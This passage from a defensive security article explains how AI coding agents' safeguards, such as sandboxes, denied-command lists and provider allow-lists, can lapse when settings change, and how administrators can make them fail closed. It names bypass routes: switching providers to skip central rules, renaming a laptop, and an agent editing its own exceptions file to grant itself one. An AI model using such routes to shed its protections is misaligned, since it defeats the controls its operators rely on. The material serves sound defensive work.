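At start-up, the corrected agent tests each one:

```
for each required safeguard:
    run its positive control
    if the control fails and no exception applies:
        record the safeguard and the cause
print the state of every safeguard
if any failure was recorded: exit
```

The two versions respond differently to three ordinary events:

| Event | Flawed version | Corrected version |
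|---|---|---|
| A developer switches to the cloud provider | Skips the download, so the agent can run the denied commands | Reads the same list from the machine and starts |
| A new system image lacks the sandbox's package | Runs commands with no limits on files or network | Exits and names the missing package |
| A build runs at night with nobody present | Allows risky actions | Denies them and continues |

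In the flawed version, every one of these sessions starts normally, and the file still shows `central_rules: on` and `sandbox: on`. If all three events coincide, as they might when a team moves a job to a new build server, the agent runs with none of its three protections. The corrected agent would print this and exit:

```
denied commands   ON    test command refused
sandbox           OFF   package bubblewrap not found
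approval          ON    nobody present; risky actions denied
Not started: the sandbox is required.
```

Only the missing package stops the build. The provider change disrupts nothing because the list is on the machine, and the headless run loses only the actions that needed approval. Most of the improvement comes from removing dependencies, so the agent refuses to start less often.

The corrected version still has gaps. The list on the machine will go out of date unless someone distributes updates. A start-up test can't detect a sandbox that crashes an hour later, so the agent also has to refuse any command it can't run in the sandbox. The cloud provider might lack a content filter that the direct route has, and the agent won't check for one unless the company adds the filter to the required block and provides its own control for it.

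Claude Code has settings for most of these parts, including device-deployed rules, the fail-closed sandbox option and a list of allowed providers. An administrator has to find and set each one separately.

### Minimum policies in current products

Some products let an organisation set a policy that individual users can't weaken. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code administrators can use the `allowedProviders` setting to list the providers through which a machine may reach Claude. Claude Code blocks unlisted providers at start-up, at login and when the session next contacts the model, so a developer can't get around the list by switching providers during a session. The error message includes what selected the provider and how to continue.

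Even when the list allows custom addresses, Claude Code accepts one only if it matches an address that an administrator has set. Otherwise, any gateway could count as permitted. The list doesn't cover proxies or other parts of the network path between the machine and the provider.

The administrator should put the list of permitted providers on the device. A developer's provider variable can stop Claude Code from downloading central settings, so a new machine would presumably never receive a list kept only in those settings. A list on the device also limits whatever the central settings allow. But it doesn't restore any safeguard that a permitted provider lacks, so the administrator has to check each provider before listing it.

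Since version 2.1.329, an administrator can instead require a claude.ai login on Anthropic's own service with the `enforceAnthropicSignIn` setting. This rules out most of the routes on which Claude Code skips the central rules. But it also stops Claude's desktop sessions on cloud providers and gateways, so it suits only companies that don't need those.

Codex separates *requirements*, which users can't override, from *managed defaults*, which they can change during a session. If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. OpenAI uses requirements for its own staff. Its *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that keeps Codex inside its sandbox, limits it to web pages from OpenAI's cache and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

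Codex can receive requirements from OpenAI's servers, from a device profile or from a system file. It merges them field by field, so a lower-ranked source can fill in a field that a higher one leaves unset. But if a developer belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the first matching group's requirements. An administrator who adds the developer to a higher-ranked group to change their sandbox policy could therefore remove the other group's rule on approvals.

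OpenAI also says that Codex runs without the centrally managed requirements if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy. According to Codex's source code, however, a failed download on Business and Enterprise accounts stops the program from loading its configuration. An administrator should test the version in use, or put the requirements on the device as well.

Administrators who enforce a Bedrock guardrail across an organisation can choose which models it covers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. The enforcement policy refers to a fixed version of the guardrail, which member accounts can't modify, and by default AWS blocks anyone from deleting a guardrail that such a policy uses.

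AWS requires a separate guardrail in each region. A single entry that covered all regions, including future ones, would be closer to a true minimum.

| Policy | Changes it survives | Changes it doesn't survive | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's allowed providers, set on the device | New provider variable or login | Use of a different AI program | Administrators of the device |
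| Claude Code's other device-deployed rules | New provider, sign-in method or project | Move to a session that Anthropic hosts | Administrators of the device; central settings can also displace them |
| Codex's requirements | User's settings and command-line options | Failed download, for central requirements, according to OpenAI's manual | The company's administrators |
| Bedrock's enforced guardrail | Application omits the guardrail or names another | Region without a guardrail, excluded model or different provider | Administrators of the organisation or account that enforces it |

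A change meant to improve security can stop one of these policies from applying. Anthropic's desktop app includes Cowork, which runs its sessions on Claude Code. By default, a Cowork session on the user's machine follows the device's managed rules. An administrator can require Cowork to run inside a full virtual machine, which isolates it better from the user's computer. According to Anthropic, the device's rules aren't present there. Isolation makes some of the rules unnecessary, but a rule about which outside services Claude may use could still matter.

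### When refusing to start stops urgent work

A safeguard that occasionally lets something through protects more than one that people turn off and leave off. Suppose a company's website fails at night, and the same fault breaks the coding agent's sandbox, so the agent won't start. The engineer on call, who wants the agent's help, may well turn off every protection and forget to turn them back on.

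Careful rollout prevents many of these situations. An administrator can first have the program report what it would have refused, then enforce the rule on a small group. If a new rule breaks a share q of machines, the chance that a random pilot group of n machines includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a rule breaks 2% of machines, a pilot on 50 machines has a 64% chance of revealing the problem, and a pilot on 150 has a 95% chance. The pilot also has to last long enough to include jobs that run only once a month. Bedrock policies suit pilots because an administrator can attach them to single accounts before attaching them to the whole organisation.

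For the cases that remain, a time-limited exception is better than a permanent opt-out. It should cover one safeguard and one job:

```
exceptions:
    - safeguard: sandbox
      job: nightly-report
      reason: new image lacks bubblewrap
      approved_by: security team
      expires: 2026-12-19
```

A company that grants three exceptions a month will have 72 in force after two years if none expires, but an average of about 1.4 at a time if each lasts fourteen days. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the file that records these exceptions, or it could grant itself one. Claude Code has an option that blocks its file tools from writing outside the working directories. The option also blocks them from writing to Claude Code's own settings files, even inside those directories, because a settings file could lift the block.

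An outage of the policy service doesn't have to stop work either. Anthropic advises companies that compute their policy with a helper program to have the program fall back on its own saved copy. Claude Code then starts with a recent policy instead of refusing to start. The saved copy may lack a restriction that an administrator added an hour earlier, but for most companies that is a smaller risk than having no policy.

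These measures don't fully resolve the conflict. Someone has to be able to approve exceptions at any hour, and that person could make a mistake or lose control of their account. An exception that expires during another emergency will stop work again. A company should probably accept the delay and have people do the repair if the agent can delete customer data. A short exception is easier to justify for an agent that only reads log files.

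### When strict defaults break existing work

Users come to depend on the access that a missing safeguard leaves open. LiteLLM lets administrators attach a list of permitted tools to a team, but before version 1.100.0 it ignored these lists and left every tool on the permitted servers available. After the fix, teams lost access to any unlisted tools they had been using. LiteLLM put the change near the top of its release notes and explained that administrators could restore the tools by adding them to the list.

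That is a reasonable way to break a workflow, because the administrator ends up with a list of permitted tools that matches what the team uses. But a busy administrator may permit everything. A record of the tools the team has called would make a narrower list almost as easy to write.

A strict setting can also remove permissions that the administrator didn't consider. Claude Code has a lock that makes it ignore every permission rule from outside the managed settings. In Cowork, the same lock discards the rules that let Claude save files in folders the user has connected, so any write that would need a prompt fails. The administrator can restore this access by adding those folders to the managed rules.

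Sometimes a safeguard slows the system down, as LiteLLM's database lookups do. A vendor can let customers turn it off, but the setting's name should mention budgets or expiry dates rather than performance. Existing customers should keep the safeguard until they choose to turn it off.

### Recording why a dependence is justified

A rule that no setting may ever affect another setting's safeguard would be too strict, since some sign-in methods remove the need for a forgery check. The developer should tie such an exemption to the property that removes the threat, not to a label such as "token sign-in". The reason should appear beside the code, with the condition under which it would stop being true:

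```
skip forgery check
    when:    the browser never adds credentials automatically
    reason:  another site can't use the visitor's sign-in
    recheck: if anyone adds sign-in by cookie
```

Codex lets an administrator require a read-only sandbox on laptops and allow writing on build machines, which it recognises by their names. The looser rule can make sense because unwanted changes to a disposable build machine usually do less harm. But OpenAI warns administrators not to treat a machine's name as proof of its identity. Someone who renames a laptop to match the pattern for build machines would also loosen its sandbox, so basing the rule on names is sound only while the company controls them.

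When reviewers disagree about whether a threat has fallen, it is safer to leave the safeguard on and let the operator turn it off by name, unless keeping it on would make the product unusable.

### What official guidance and law require

In 2023, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published voluntary guidance on secure design with partner agencies in several countries. The agencies ask software makers to ship products with protections already on and at no extra charge, so that customers don't have to work through a long "hardening guide" to make them safe. They also suggest replacing hardening guides with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of each change that weakens the product.

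A loosening guide would help only with links the vendor had already discovered. If the file-sharing vendor knew that its southern region had no scanner, the guide could list a move to that region among the changes that reduce protection. CISA's advice concentrates on how a product is set up when customers receive it and on security settings. It doesn't specifically address defaults that change when someone alters an unrelated option.

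The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding. It requires manufacturers to supply products with a secure default configuration and a way to reset them to their original state, with an exception for tailor-made products if the business customer agrees. The Act's requirements take effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
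| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties begin, including secure defaults |

The Act covers software that companies supply commercially in the EU, along with any remote processing by the manufacturer that the software needs to function, so it probably covers a coding agent that developers install. It generally doesn't cover a cloud provider's interface to a model when that interface is offered as a standalone service, although many of the missing filters are in such interfaces.

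The Act doesn't expressly mention defaults that depend on another setting. A manufacturer could ship a program with every safeguard on that still loses one when the customer changes provider. Two other duties are more relevant. The manufacturer has to assess risks under foreseeable use, including the environment in which the product will run, and use with a common provider or in an automated build seems foreseeable. It also has to tell users how changes to the product can affect the security of their data. If regulators read "changes" to include settings, manufacturers would have to document links such as the one between a storage region and a malware scanner, but they could still leave the link in place.
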